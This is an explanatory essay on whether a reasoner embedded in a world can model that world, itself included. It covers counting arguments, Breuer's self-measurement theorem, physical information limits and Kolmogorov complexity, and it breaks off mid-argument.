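# Whether a Reasoner Can Contain a Model of a World That Contains It

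## What it means to model a world that contains the modeler

A world model is a description from which someone can work out what the world is like or what will happen in it. The description can be in a brain, in a computer's memory or on paper. An embedded reasoner is a physical part of the world it models. Every human is one, and so is every computer that simulates its surroundings. A complete model of such a reasoner's world would have to describe both the reasoner and the model itself, because the model is stored in the reasoner's memory, which is part of that world. Logicians, computer scientists, physicists and philosophers have asked whether a reasoner can have such a model, but they have often meant different things by "model".

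*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that live inside their environments, and it opens with two characters who illustrate the problem plainly. Alexei is playing a video game. He presses buttons and sees pixels, and he can hold the whole game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy is inside the environment she is trying to understand. She is smaller than it and made of the same stuff, and whatever she thinks or does is an event in it.

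Emmy, the agent in Demski and Garrabrant's "Embedded Agency", is part of the environment she models, which causes two problems. First, to model the environment in every detail, she must model herself in every detail, and that self-model would have to be as "big" as the whole of her. As the paper puts it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." Second, her model affects the environment it describes, so "different maps create different worlds". "Embedded Agency" gives the example of someone who wants to map the final route of a road under construction. Because the construction crew will see the map and build the road so as to prove it wrong, no map of the route can be accurate.

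The two problems are independent. The road crew would still be a problem for a map-maker with unlimited paper, and Emmy would lack room even if nobody ever looked at her maps. Both problems are also stated informally. "Big" has no unit here (Demski and Garrabrant themselves put the word in quotation marks), and "every detail" might mean the position of each particle or only the program that Emmy runs.

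The ideal that Emmy falls short of is much older. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, which grew out of a 1795 lecture, Laplace (1902, English translation) imagined an intelligence that knows, for one instant, all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it, and that can analyze these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", and it would know the future as well as the past. Laplace drew his evidence that the idea made sense from astronomy. Halley had recognized the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as a single comet and predicted its return for the end of 1758 or the beginning of 1759. Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn on it and predicted that it would pass closest to the Sun toward the beginning of April 1759. According to Laplace, observation confirmed this date.

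Clairaut could leave himself out of his calculation because it would not affect a comet's motion. Laplace's intelligence has to know the situation of everything, but Laplace does not say where the intelligence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* suggests that he probably had God in mind, which would make the intelligence an outside observer, like Alexei. If the intelligence is inside the universe, it must also know the positions of its own particles.

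### A world of eight bits

A very small world makes the claims easier to distinguish. It consists of eight bits in a row, each with the value 0 or 1, and its time passes in ticks. The first five bits are the outside, and the last three are a reasoner's memory. A state is a complete specification of a system at one moment, so a state of this world lists all eight values, such as 10110 010, with the memory after the gap. The world has 2⁸ = 256 possible states, the outside alone has 32, and the memory has 8.

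The state has to cover everything, including memory, because what happens next may depend on any of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about the real universe, using the example of a woman who stays outdoors because she notices a bright star, Sirius. The light that reaches her was outside the solar system a month earlier, so even a perfect description of the solar system at that time does not determine what she does tonight.

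A deterministic law assigns exactly one next state to each state. More generally, according to the encyclopedia, the way things are at one time fixes how they go thereafter "as a matter of natural law", meaning that the state and the laws together logically entail the later states. Whether anyone can work out those later states is a separate question. The encyclopedia firmly distinguishes determinism from predictability, which Laplace's passage makes easy to confuse.

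Under the ring law, one possible law for the eight bits, every bit moves one place to the right at each tick, and the last bit moves to the front. Starting from 10110 010, the world becomes 01011 001, then 10101 100, then 01010 110. At tick 3 the memory reads 110, which matches the third, fourth and fifth outside bits at tick 0, so the memory now contains a correct record of part of the past. At tick 0 the memory read 010, which matches the first three outside bits at tick 3, so it also contained a correct forecast.

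Definitions in this field are often broad on purpose. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) counts a device as having answered a question correctly even when it gets the answer right by accident. This breadth is useful in an impossibility proof, because if no device can do something even by luck, none can do it by thinking. But it is a weakness when the aim is to show that a reasoner can model its world, since three bits moving around a ring would meet the definition, and most people would reasonably hesitate to say that the bits had predicted anything.

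A different law, the contrary law, models Demski and Garrabrant's road crew in the toy world. At each tick, it sets the fifth outside bit to the opposite of the first memory bit and leaves all other bits unchanged. If the reasoner uses its first memory bit to predict the fifth outside bit at the next tick, with 1 meaning 1 and 0 meaning 0, the prediction will always be wrong.

### Programs, Turing machines and code as data

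A toy world of eight bits is large enough to illustrate the arguments about embedded reasoners that concern size or contrariness, but too small for those about what can be computed at all.

A program is a finite list of exact instructions. The standard way to make "exact instructions" precise is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine with an endless tape of squares, each holding one symbol, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite number of internal states. Each instruction specifies, for a given state and scanned symbol, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right or stay, and which state to enter next. The encyclopedia's smallest example has two states and starts on a tape of 0s. In state 1 it writes 0, moves right and enters state 2; in state 2 it writes 1,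 moves right and returns to state 1, so it writes 0101… without end.

The word "state" has two meanings here. A Turing machine's internal state is only a small part of its condition. To predict what the machine will do from now on, one also needs the contents of the tape and the position of the head. Turing called the three together the complete configuration, which is what "state" meant for the eight bits.

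A function is computable if some program halts with the right answer for every input. The definition sets no limit on the program's memory or running time, so a computable function may be impossible to compute in practice. According to the encyclopedia, some would need more memory than anyone could build out of all the atoms in the universe. If a function is not computable, no program can calculate it for every input, even with unlimited memory and time. Most computer scientists also accept the Church–Turing thesis that some Turing machine can compute whatever can be computed at all, which would rule out every other method too. In the eight-bit world, every law is computable because it is a table of 256 rows, and a program can look up a row. Computability theory doesn't determine whether that table fits into three bits of memory.

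The notion explains how Alexei gets his advantage. Demski and Garrabrant's formal example of an agent like him is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, which weighs every computable environment and chooses its actions accordingly. AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the environments it considers could contain it.

Turing's most useful step here was to write programs in the same alphabet as everything else. In his notation, internal state number *i* becomes the letter D followed by *i* copies of A, and symbol number *j* becomes D followed by *j* copies of C, with 0 as symbol number zero. The instruction "in state 1, reading 0, write 0, move right, go into state 2" then becomes DADDRDAA. Replacing A with 1, D with 3 and R with 5 turns this into the number 31335311, and a whole program becomes one longer number. People call this treating code as data, because a program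 can copy, search or alter another program as it would any other text.

A universal Turing machine is a single machine that can run any program written on its tape. One region of the tape holds the instructions of the machine it imitates, and another holds a growing list of that machine's complete configurations. The universal machine reads the latest configuration, finds the instruction that applies, writes the resulting configuration, and repeats. An ordinary computer works in much the same way. The program on the tape can be the universal machine's own, and many puzzles about self-prediction, including the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops), start from a program that takes a description of itself as input.

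### What "containing a model" can mean

The claim that a reasoner contains a model of its world can mean at least seven things, some stronger than others.

| Strength | What the reasoner has | In the eight-bit world |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The present state of everything, itself included | Memory bits from which a reader can recover all eight bits at the same tick |
| Laws and starting state | The rule of change and the state at the beginning, with the consequences perhaps not worked out | Memory bits that pick out "ring law, from 10110 010" on some list of possibilities |
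| Own code | The program that the reasoner itself runs | Memory bits that pick out the rule by which the memory changes |
| Forecast | A future state, before it occurs | At tick 1, memory bits that give the whole state at tick 3 |
| Late calculation | A state, after it has occurred | At tick 9, memory bits that give the whole state at tick 3 |
| All questions | A correct answer to any yes-or-no question about the world | One memory bit that ends up right, whichever question came in |
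| Approximation | Any of these with errors, gaps or probabilities | The number of 1s outside, or the next state nine times in ten |

Demski and Garrabrant have the record in mind when they write that an agent cannot fit inside its own head. They later allow that an agent smaller than the world might still have the right model of it, knowing the true physics and the initial conditions but able to work out the consequences only very approximately. They call this logical uncertainty, which is doubt about what follows from things one already knows. The two passages are consistent because an agent can have room for the law and the starting state without having room for the record. Writing out a thousand ticks of the eight-bit world takes 8,000 bits, while the ring law takes one sentence and the starting state takes eight bits.

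A self-model that contains only the reasoner's code can be tiny compared with the reasoner. For example, the machine that writes 0101… has only four instructions, but its complete configuration grows for as long as it runs. A self-model has to match the reasoner in every detail only if it describes the reasoner's full present state. The premise that Emmy's self-model is as big as Emmy depends on this second meaning of "self-model".

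Timing separates the forecast from the late calculation. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?*, a paper on the hypothesis that the universe is a computer simulation, distinguishes *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022)

A "simulation from within" includes the computer that runs it, while in a "simulation from without" the computer's internal state has no tie to the state of the universe. To predict a later state, a computer simulating from within must start from an earlier state that includes its own configuration. If Laplace's intelligence were inside the universe, it would have to do the same and finish before the later state arrived. A computer that finished a year afterwards would still have calculated the state of the world, itself included, but too late to predict it.

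Wolpert treats both timings within one scheme. An observer considers a question, sees the event, and then answers; a predictor considers the question and answers before the event. Either way, the answer must be correct in every possible history in which that question came up. Under this standard of all questions, the reasoner needs only one bit of output at a time, so it never has to store the whole state. But it fails if there is even one question it cannot be sure of getting right, and the eight-bit world allows 2²⁵⁶ yes-or-no questions, roughly 10⁷⁷, because each amounts to a set of states ("is the state one of these?"). Wolpert's two theorems about Laplace's predictor concern guaranteed answers of this kind, and Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, claimed only that his results prove Laplace wrong "in a limited sense".

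The other impossibility results also apply to only one or two of the seven strengths each. Counting arguments, which compare the number of states a memory can take with the number the world can take, apply to the record. Arguments from defiance, like the one about the road crew, apply to forecasts that the world can react to and to the requirement to answer every question. Arguments from speed apply to the forecast but not to the late calculation.

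Approximation helps more in some cases than in others. A reasoner without room for a full model can drop variables, as Clairaut did when he treated the solar system as a handful of bodies. But this helps little against the road crew, which can defy a rough map as easily as a detailed one, even if the rough map shows only whether the road will pass north or south of a lake. Demski and Garrabrant suspect that approximation has similar limits in general. They argue that embedded agents need more than approximate versions of what Alexei does, because some of the agents' problems differ in kind from his.

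## Recording the whole world in one of its parts

Demski and Garrabrant's remark that an agent can't fit inside its own head has a short proof if we measure size in bits. A memory of *k* bits has 2ᵏ possible states, and a world of *n* bits has 2ⁿ. To recover the world's state from the memory, a reader needs a reading rule, a fixed table that pairs each memory state with one world state. The table has 2ᵏ rows, so it lists at most 2ᵏ different world states. If *n* is larger than *k*, the table omits at least half of all world states, and the reader recovers the wrong state whenever the world is in one of those. In the eight-bit world, the table has 8 rows for 256 states.

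Mathematicians call this the pigeonhole argument, because if 256 pigeons go into 8 holes, some hole must hold several. Here each memory reading goes with 32 world states, one for every arrangement of the outside bits, and the reading rule can pick only one of them. In general, the record is exact in one state out of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ, a fraction that depends only on the number of bits outside the memory. A reasoner whose memory took up 990 bits of a 1,000-bit world would still have an exact record in only one state out of 1,024.

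The count also understates the reasoner's difficulty, because it ignores the space that the reading rule takes up. A reasoner that does its own reading has to store the rule somewhere, and its memory must also describe its processor and sense organs, since they are part of the world.

A three-bit memory outside the eight-bit world could also record at most 8 of its 256 states, but those could be any eight. A memory inside the world has to meet an extra condition. Each row of its table must pair a reading with a world state that ends in that reading. A row that pairs 010 with 10110 011 can never be right, because whenever the memory reads 010, the world's last three bits are 010. If someone filled in the table with random world states, each row would have a one-in-eight chance of meeting this condition, so on average the table would have one usable row.

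The condition is easier to meet than it sounds. A reader who sees the memory already knows its three bits and can copy them into the description, so only the five outside bits need a rule. One rule is "the outside is the memory followed by 00". For the reading 010, it gives the description 01000 010. The rule is correct in eight world states, the most that the count allows. In one sense, then, Emmy can easily have a self-model as big as herself, because every memory is a perfect record of itself. But that record uses up all the bits, so the reader can learn about the outside only what happens to follow from them.

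### When the outside depends on the memory

The figure of 8 in 256 holds only if all 256 states can occur. If the outside is correlated with the memory, fewer states can occur, and three bits may be enough. Under the ring law, which shifts every bit one place around the ring at each tick, a world that starts from 00010 111 passes through only eight states before it repeats.

| Tick | Outside | Memory |
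|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00010 | 111 |
| 1 | 10001 | 011 |
| 2 | 11000 | 101 |
| 3 | 11100 | 010 |
| 4 | 01110 | 001 |
| 5 | 10111 | 000 |
| 6 | 01011 | 100 |
| 7 | 00101 | 110 |

The memory holds a different value at every tick, so a reader who knows the law and the starting state can always recover all eight bits from the three in memory. Most starting states work less well. From 10110 010, the memory holds 010 at ticks 0 and 6 and 101 at ticks 5 and 7, so the reader can be certain of the whole state at only four of the eight ticks.

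A memory can hold an exact record of the world in every possible state only if no two possible states share a memory reading. Weaker correlations help a little. For example, if the fifth outside bit always equals the first memory bit, only 128 world states are possible, and the best reading rule covers 8 of them. Regularities also allow some large worlds to have short descriptions, but the reader still has to work out the present state from the description. Many parts of the real world are correlated, as a thermometer is with the air around it, but no known law makes the state of one brain or computer determine the position of every particle elsewhere.

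### A map of England on English soil

The counting argument does not apply to infinite worlds. The whole numbers pair off exactly with the multiples of ten (1 with 10, 2 with 20, and so on), even though the multiples of ten are only some of the whole numbers. In 1888 the German mathematician Richard Dedekind defined a set as infinite if its members can pair off one to one with the members of a proper part of it. His example was the set of all his possible thoughts. Each thought pairs with the further thought that it can be an object of his thinking, and thoughts of this second kind are only some of his possible thoughts. The example does not settle whether a human mind contains infinitely many thoughts.

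The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the idea in an essay at the end of *The World and the Individual* (1899). He imagined someone levelling a patch of ground in England and drawing a perfect map of England on it. The patch is part of England, so the map has to include a smaller copy of itself, which has to include a still smaller copy, and so on without end. Royce saw no contradiction in this. The endless series follows from a single plan to draw a perfect map.

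The series closes in on a single spot on the map that lies exactly over the place it depicts. If the scale is 1:1,000, any two places are a thousand times closer together on the map than on the ground. Suppose a walker starts at York Minster and goes to the point on the map that depicts it. That point is itself a place in England, so the map has another point that depicts it, and the walker goes there next. Each leg is a thousand times shorter than the one before, and the walk converges on the spot that lies over its own location. There cannot be two such spots, because the distance between them on the map would have to equal the distance on the ground and also be a thousandth of it. This is the contraction theorem, which the Polish mathematician Stefan Banach published in general form in 1922. It requires that the map lie wholly inside the country and shrink all distances by at least some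 fixed factor, and that the country have no points missing, even on its border.

The spot on the map that depicts itself is a fixed point, a value that a function maps to itself. The painter can give it any color. Every other point must match the place it depicts. If that place is open ground, the painter copies the ground's color. If it is on the map, the painter looks up the place that *it* depicts, and repeats this until reaching open ground, which always takes finitely many steps. The countryside outside the map therefore determines the color of every point on the map except the fixed point.

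An endless row of bits works in the same way. If the bits are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every tenth bit can be memory, with bit 10 recording bit 1, bit 20 recording bit 2, and bit 100 recording bit 10, which is itself part of the memory. For any setting of the outside bits, there is exactly one way to fill in the memory so that it records the entire row, itself included. In the eight-bit world, a reading rule can work for at most 8 of the 32 possible settings of the outside bits, while here a single rule works for all of them. The memory is still wrong in some states of the row, such as those where bit 10 differs from bit 1.

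On real soil the series would stop quickly. England is roughly 600 kilometers long, so at a scale of 1:1000 the map would be 600 meters long and the map on the map 60 centimeters. The next three would be 0.6 millimeters, 0.6 micrometers and 0.6 nanometers long. The third of these is a few atoms across, and the map after it would be smaller than an atom.

### How many bits the universe has

Finer ink wouldn't rescue the map, if current physics is right. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued from the thermodynamics of black holes that a system with energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* can hold only a limited amount of information *I*. In bits, the limit is

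*I* ≤ 2π*RE* / (ħ*c* ln 2)

where *c* is the speed of light, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the factor ln 2 converts the result into bits. For an object at rest this comes to about 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits for each kilogram of mass and meter of radius. Something with the mass and size of a human brain (1.5 kilograms and a radius of 7 centimeters) could therefore hold at most about 3 × 10⁴² bits. A brain's actual memory must be far smaller, since the limit counts every physical difference there could be between one lump of matter of that size and another.

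Because of this limit, an infinite world doesn't help a finite reasoner. Royce's map needs infinitely many distinguishable details in a bounded patch of ground, and the endless row of bits needs an endless memory. A reasoner with finite size and energy has a finite memory in any world, and the pigeonhole argument applies even more strongly if the world is infinite.

The best-known estimate of how much information the universe can register comes from the physicist Seth Lloyd's *Computational Capacity of the Universe* (2002). It covers the part of the universe within our horizon, the boundary of the region from which signals have had time to reach us. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct quantum states available, which follows from the maximum entropy. Ordinary matter would reach its maximum entropy if all of it turned into radiation. Lloyd's result for matter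 is about 10⁹⁰ bits, which would use every degree of freedom of every particle. If gravity can also store information, the limit depends on area. Lloyd divides the area of the horizon by the square of the Planck length (1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ meters) and gets about 10¹²⁰ bits.

He also calculated how many elementary steps the same region could have performed since the big bang. According to the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with average energy *E* above its lowest level needs at least πħ/(2*E*) seconds to move between two perfectly distinguishable states. More energy therefore allows more steps per second, and the universe's energy allows about 10¹²⁰ steps in about 10¹⁰ years. For a universe close to the critical density, which divides universes that expand forever from those that collapse again, the formula for the number of steps simplifies to the square of the ratio of the universe's age to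 the Planck time (5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds).

These figures are rough. With Lloyd's own inputs, the last formula gives about 3 × 10¹²¹, and he notes that the factors of 2π he dropped would raise the total to 10¹²³, but a thousandfold error makes no difference here. His deliberately high estimate for the memory of all the world's computers in 2002 was 10²¹ bits. Using all of that memory, they could have exactly recorded at most about one in every 2 to the power of 10⁹⁰ possible states of the universe, since subtracting 10²¹ from 10⁹⁰ barely changes the exponent.

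The pigeonhole argument compares the number of states a memory could be in with the number the world could be in. The universe's maximum capacity measures the second number, so it is the relevant figure even though the universe is nowhere near maximum entropy. A reasoner that could rule out most of those states in advance would need fewer bits, as in the ring world. Lloyd also reads his numbers as a minimum for a quantum computer that simulates the universe directly. In Edge's *The Computational Universe*, he specifies that he means simulating the whole universe "accurately and exactly". A smaller machine would have to simulate only part of the universe or simulate it less exactly.

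### Breuer's theorem

The memory was wrong in some states of the endless row of bits, even though counting imposed no limit there. In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), the philosopher of physics Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all present states of a system that contains the observer. His theorem covers both the endless row and the finite cases.

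The proof uses two maps between states. The first is restriction, which takes a state of the whole system to the state of the observer within it. In the eight-bit world it simply drops the first five bits. The second is the inference map. It goes from the state that the observer is in after a measurement to the set of world states that the observer then regards as possible. An exact measurement leaves only one member in that set. (The names vary in the later literature. Mayburov (2004), in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem*, uses "inference map" for the first of the two, while *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) uses it for a map from the observer's state back to a world state, and points out that this map can be ambiguous.)

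Breuer's consistency condition connects the two maps. If an observer in state *m* infers that the world may be in state *w*, then the restriction of *w* must be *m*. An observer that violated the condition would infer from its own state that it is in a different one. The rows of the reading rule had to meet the same requirement.

Take two different world states, *w* and *v*, that restrict to the same observer state *m*. The states 10110 010 and 00110 010 are such a pair, because the memory is 010 in both. If the observer can establish *w* exactly, there is some observer state from which it infers *w* and nothing else, and by the consistency condition that state must be *m*. If it can also establish *v* exactly, then by the same reasoning it infers *v* and nothing else from *m*. But the inference map gives only one set for *m*, and *w* and *v* are different, so the observer cannot establish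 both exactly. It also cannot tell them apart in some less exact way, because it is in state *m* in both cases and so draws the same conclusions.

An outside observer with eight bits of memory could tell apart all 256 states of the eight-bit world by using a different reading for each. The consistency condition doesn't apply to this observer because its own state is not part of what it measures.

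Breuer's result holds for both classical and quantum systems. It also holds whether they change deterministically or randomly, because the proof does not refer to how states change over time. The proof requires that the state of the whole world determine the observer's state, and that at least two world states leave the observer in the same state. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains that such pairs exist in classical physics because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom than the whole. They also exist in quantum mechanics, for a reason connected with entanglement. In the endless row of bits, two rows that differ only in bit 1 are such a pair, so Breuer's argument applies to this infinite world even though the pigeonhole argument does not. Breuer's argument does not apply to the ring world that starts from 00010 111, because each of its eight possible states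 has a different memory reading.

The theorem also allows an observer to know some states of its world exactly, as the three-bit memory does in up to eight cases. It rules out only distinguishing *all* of them. Mayburov reports that people often interpret the incompleteness of self-description as an analogue of Gödel's theorem, the result that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. The comparison seems loose for Breuer's version, since his proof contains no self-contradictory question and requires only that the state of the part doesn't determine the state of the whole.

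*Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) gives an argument closer to Gödel's. Aerts treats an observation as a yes-or-no outcome that shows up in the observer's own state afterwards. An observer is perfect for a property if its outcome is right whatever state the observed system is in. Aerts argues that an observer cannot perfectly observe that it is perfect, using a diagonal argument, which constructs a case where the observer's answer must be wrong. He concludes that no observer can perfectly observe its own state, which he considers closely in line with Breuer's result. His proof assumes that an observer can always swap its yes and its no, an assumption Breuer does not need. Aerts also allows that real observers can be right with high probability, and that a second observer could confirm the first one's perfection, though the second would then face the same question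 about itself.

### Why "present" matters

The consistency condition compares the observer's state with the world's state at the same moment, so it doesn't restrict how the observer's memory relates to an earlier state of the world. Suppose that the ring world always starts in a state of the form 00*abc*000, where *a*, *b* and *c* can each be 0 or 1. At tick 0 the memory contains 000 in all eight cases, so the observer can't distinguish them. By tick 3 the bits have moved three places, and the world's state is 00000*abc*. From its memory the observer can now infer all eight bits as they were at tick 0, including the 000 in its own memory. Computers that calculate the state of their own world after a delay also rely on the condition not applying between different times.

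However, an observer cannot distinguish all the past states of its world if the law is reversible and any starting state is possible. Under the ring law, every state has exactly one predecessor and one successor. An observer that could distinguish all 256 states of three ticks ago could therefore apply the law to each of them and distinguish all 256 present states, which Breuer's theorem rules out. The observer in the example succeeds only because its world had eight possible starting states.

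### Quantum self-measurement

Quantum mechanics adds another kind of pair of states that an observer can't tell apart. Two electrons can share a state in which their spins come out opposite whenever an experimenter measures both along the same direction. They can also share a state in which the spins come out opposite along the vertical but equal along any horizontal direction. In both states, each electron by itself gives "up" or "down" with even odds in every direction. The states differ only in the correlations between the spins, which physicists call EPR correlations after Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen. If the observer takes the place of one of the electrons, its own state is the same in both cases. Breuer derived the corollary that observers cannot measure the EPR correlations between themselves and an outside system. Another observer with access to both can measure them.

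Breuer later applied this to measurement, under the name of subjective decoherence. Suppose an observer measures a particle in a superposition of two states. If the Schrödinger equation governs the observer as well, the two end up entangled, in a superposition of "particle in state 1, observer reads 1" and "particle in state 2, observer reads 2". In an ordinary mixture, only one of these is the case, with the same probabilities. The two situations differ in their interference, which only a measurement on particle and observer together could reveal. Averaged over the particle, the observer's state is the same in both, so by Breuer's theorem the observer cannot tell which situation it is in. If that is right, a measurement might look to the observer as though the superposition had collapsed into one outcome, even though it hadn't.

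Mayburov explains why this falls short of an account of collapse. The observer's states agree only as statistical averages over many runs. In any single run of the mixture, the observer is in one definite state, either that of reading 1 or that of reading 2, and neither equals the averaged state that the entangled case gives. The theorem's premise then fails, and an observer could in principle tell the two situations apart. According to Mayburov, Breuer accepted this for single runs. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* also disputes Breuer's claim for the collection of many runs. The disagreement is over whether the observer's state in quantum mechanics is an average over runs or something definite in each one, not over Breuer's theorem itself. Mayburov's own solution adds a second component to the quantum state to represent what the observer finds in each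 run.

Another debate is about whether an observer can sometimes benefit from being inside the system it measures. In 1983 and 1987, the philosopher David Albert described a quantum automaton that measures a property of some system and then a property of that system and the automaton's own memory taken together. The two properties are incompatible, meaning that no quantum state lets an outside observer predict both with certainty. Albert argued that the automaton could predict both, and so know something about itself that nobody else could. Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, replied that the automaton can predict and measure both properties but cannot *know* both at the same time. Neither position conflicts with Breuer, because an observer with privileged access to two of its own properties may still be unable to distinguish all the states of the whole.

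Some physicists doubt that self-measurement makes sense. Svozil (2016) likens trying to measure a state without disturbing it to Baron Munchausen's feat of pulling himself up by his own efforts. He argues that because quantum systems exchange energy in discrete portions, there is a fundamental limit on how well they can inspect themselves. *Intelligent qubits* (2026) is stricter and allows measurement only from outside the measured system, because it holds that self-measurement inevitably leads to paradoxes of self-reference. This rule also excludes an observer who applies quantum mechanics to a universe that includes that observer, much as the standard axioms of set theory exclude a set of all sets. Breuer's proof does not justify so broad a ban. It allows an observer to measure the world it belongs to and get a consistent result, although that result will not always single out one state.

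## Short descriptions of large worlds

The pigeonhole argument proves that a small memory cannot hold a different record for every state a large world might be in. But a reasoner only has to describe the world it actually lives in, and some very large worlds have very short descriptions. A model inside the world therefore need not leave anything out just because it is smaller than the world.

The usual measure of how short a description can be is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string of bits and then halts. A billion zeros have a low complexity, because a short program can print 0 a billion times. A billion coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a billion bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that contains a copy of them.

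The definition assumes that a particular universal machine runs the programs, but the choice of machine matters little for long strings. Any universal machine can run a translator for another machine's programs, so switching machines changes a string's complexity by at most the length of a translator, however long the string is.

Most strings hardly compress. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 has a description that saves more than ten bits.

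A world with a simple law and a simple beginning is one of the exceptions. Suppose that its law is deterministic and computable, and that each of its states is a finite string. A program can then store the law and the starting state, apply the law *t* times, and print the result. This gives an upper limit:

complexity of the state at tick *t* ≤ length of the law + length of the starting state + about log₂ *t*

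The last term is there because the program must contain the number *t*, which has about log₂ *t* binary digits. A small overhead covers the loop and the marks that separate the pieces. This term grows very slowly. A million ticks takes 20 bits, a billion takes 30, and the age of our universe in units of the Planck time would take about 203.

The formula saves no bits in the eight-bit world, because the starting state already takes eight bits. A reversible law such as the ring law also can't turn a complicated starting state into a simple one, because anyone with a short description of the present state could run the law backwards and get a short description of the start.

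### A million steps of rule 30

Rule 30, which the physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced in 1983, shows how large the saving can be. It is a cellular automaton, a row of black (1) and white (0) cells that is endless in both directions. All the cells change together at each step according to their neighbors. If a cell's left neighbor is white, the cell becomes black when it or its right neighbor is black. If the left neighbor is black, the cell becomes black only when it and its right neighbor are both white. A table of this rule has eight entries, one for each pattern of three cells, and in the standard order they are 00011110, which is 30 in binary. There are 256 such rules, so eight bits are enough to specify one.

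From a single black cell, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The pattern grows by one cell on each side at every step, so after a million steps it spans 2,000,001 cells. Copying out that row would take about two million bits, but a program can generate it from 29: eight for the rule number, one for the start, and 20 for the step count, because a million is just under 2²⁰. The program is also short. In Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, a single line of code generates the column of cells below the original black one.

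The column shows that a string can look random and still have a tiny description. Of its first million cells, 500,768 are black, about what a fair coin would give. Wolfram adds in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* that the column does not start to repeat in its first billion steps, though no one has proved that it never will.

This doesn't contradict the pigeonhole argument, because the row is one of the very few of its length that 29 bits can describe. Part of such a world could also hold the description, since 29 bits fit into 29 cells. Worlds of this kind can also contain computers. Rule 110, another of the 256 rules, can run any program from a suitable starting row, although a row that includes a program needs a longer description than one black cell.

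### Wholes that are simpler than their parts

Most of the 29 bits encode the step count. A program that prints every row in turn without stopping doesn't need a step count, so the entire history of rule 30 has a shorter description than most of its individual rows.

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, applies the same idea to universes. He assumes that a universe's time passes in discrete steps and that a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. He then imagines a programmer who runs every possible program on one computer. The first program gets every second step of the computer's time, the second gets every second step of what remains, and so on. Every program keeps getting steps, so the computer eventually reaches each moment of each computable universe. The master program that does this scheduling is very short. But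 nearly all individual histories are incompressible, by the same counting argument that applies to strings, so producing one arbitrary history alone usually takes a far longer program than producing them all.

That construction needs many universes. Tegmark's *Does the universe in fact contain almost no information?* (1996) argues that ordinary quantum mechanics may produce the same effect in ours. He defines the complexity of a wavefunction (the quantum description of a system's state) as the length of the shortest program that calculates its value at any given point to any requested accuracy. This lets him describe a continuous world without infinitely long strings. He assumes that the early universe was in a highly symmetric state with a short description. If the Schrödinger equation always holds, today's wavefunction follows from that state and the equation, so its description is hardly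 longer.

Tegmark explains why the world nevertheless looks complicated. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out a perfectly uniform beginning, so the early universe was in a superposition of slightly different densities. Gravity amplified the differences until the wavefunction contained Earth in one place and Earth a meter further north. Decoherence, the effect of constant contact with the surroundings, prevents anyone inside from seeing more than one alternative. In Tegmark's example, an experimenter named Angélica measures the spins of *n* silver atoms, each of which comes out up or down with even odds. The wavefunction afterwards contains every possible list of results and is as easy to describe as before, but each Angélica in it sees only one list, which typically takes *n* bits to describe.

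Tegmark says that the argument fails if measurement really collapses the wavefunction, because each of Angélica's measurements would then add a bit to the description of the world. Ćirković (2001), in *Is the Universe Really So Simple?*, adds that it fails if evaporating black holes destroy information, as Stephen Hawking had proposed. He also objects that physics deals only with the information observers find in their own branch of the wavefunction. He compares the case to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book and can be described in one sentence, although most of its books have no description much shorter than themselves.

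### The cost of an address

Ćirković's objection matters especially to an embedded reasoner. Someone who knew only the rule for the Library of Babel would have an exact model of the library but wouldn't know what was in the book in front of them. A reasoner can use such a model for prediction only if it also knows where it is in the world.

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, gives the extreme example of the string 11011100101…, which lists the whole numbers in binary one after another. It contains every finite string, so it contains a complete record of our universe if a finite string can encode one. The program that prints it is very short. But finding the record requires specifying where it begins, and the obvious way to do that is to give the record itself, read as a binary number, so the program and the location together are no shorter than the record.

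In a single universe with definite contents, an observer's address takes few bits to specify. Hutter estimates that some 3 × 10²² stars have ever existed, so picking one from a list ordered by when they formed takes about 75 bits. Picking Earth out of eight planets takes 3 more, and picking one person out of seven billion takes 33. The full address is 111 bits, or about 14 bytes. For comparison, he guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics plus gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and suspects that the shortest version might be a tenth of that. Hutter therefore proposes to judge theories that reproduce everything the observer has seen by the combined length of the law, the starting state and the address.

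His figures leave out chance events, which he counts separately. In Tegmark's universe the address must include them, because a reasoner has to specify which branch it is in before it can specify where it is within that branch. If a billion even-odds quantum events have affected its surroundings, specifying the branch in full takes about a billion bits. Tegmark's short description may be a correct model of everything that exists, but it makes the reasoner's own surroundings only slightly easier to record.

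### When the part has the longer description

Vladimir Nesov, who writes on decision theory, has a different objection to the size argument. He denies that a reasoner must have a shorter description than the world that contains it. Programs of very different lengths can behave identically, and any of them can describe that behavior.

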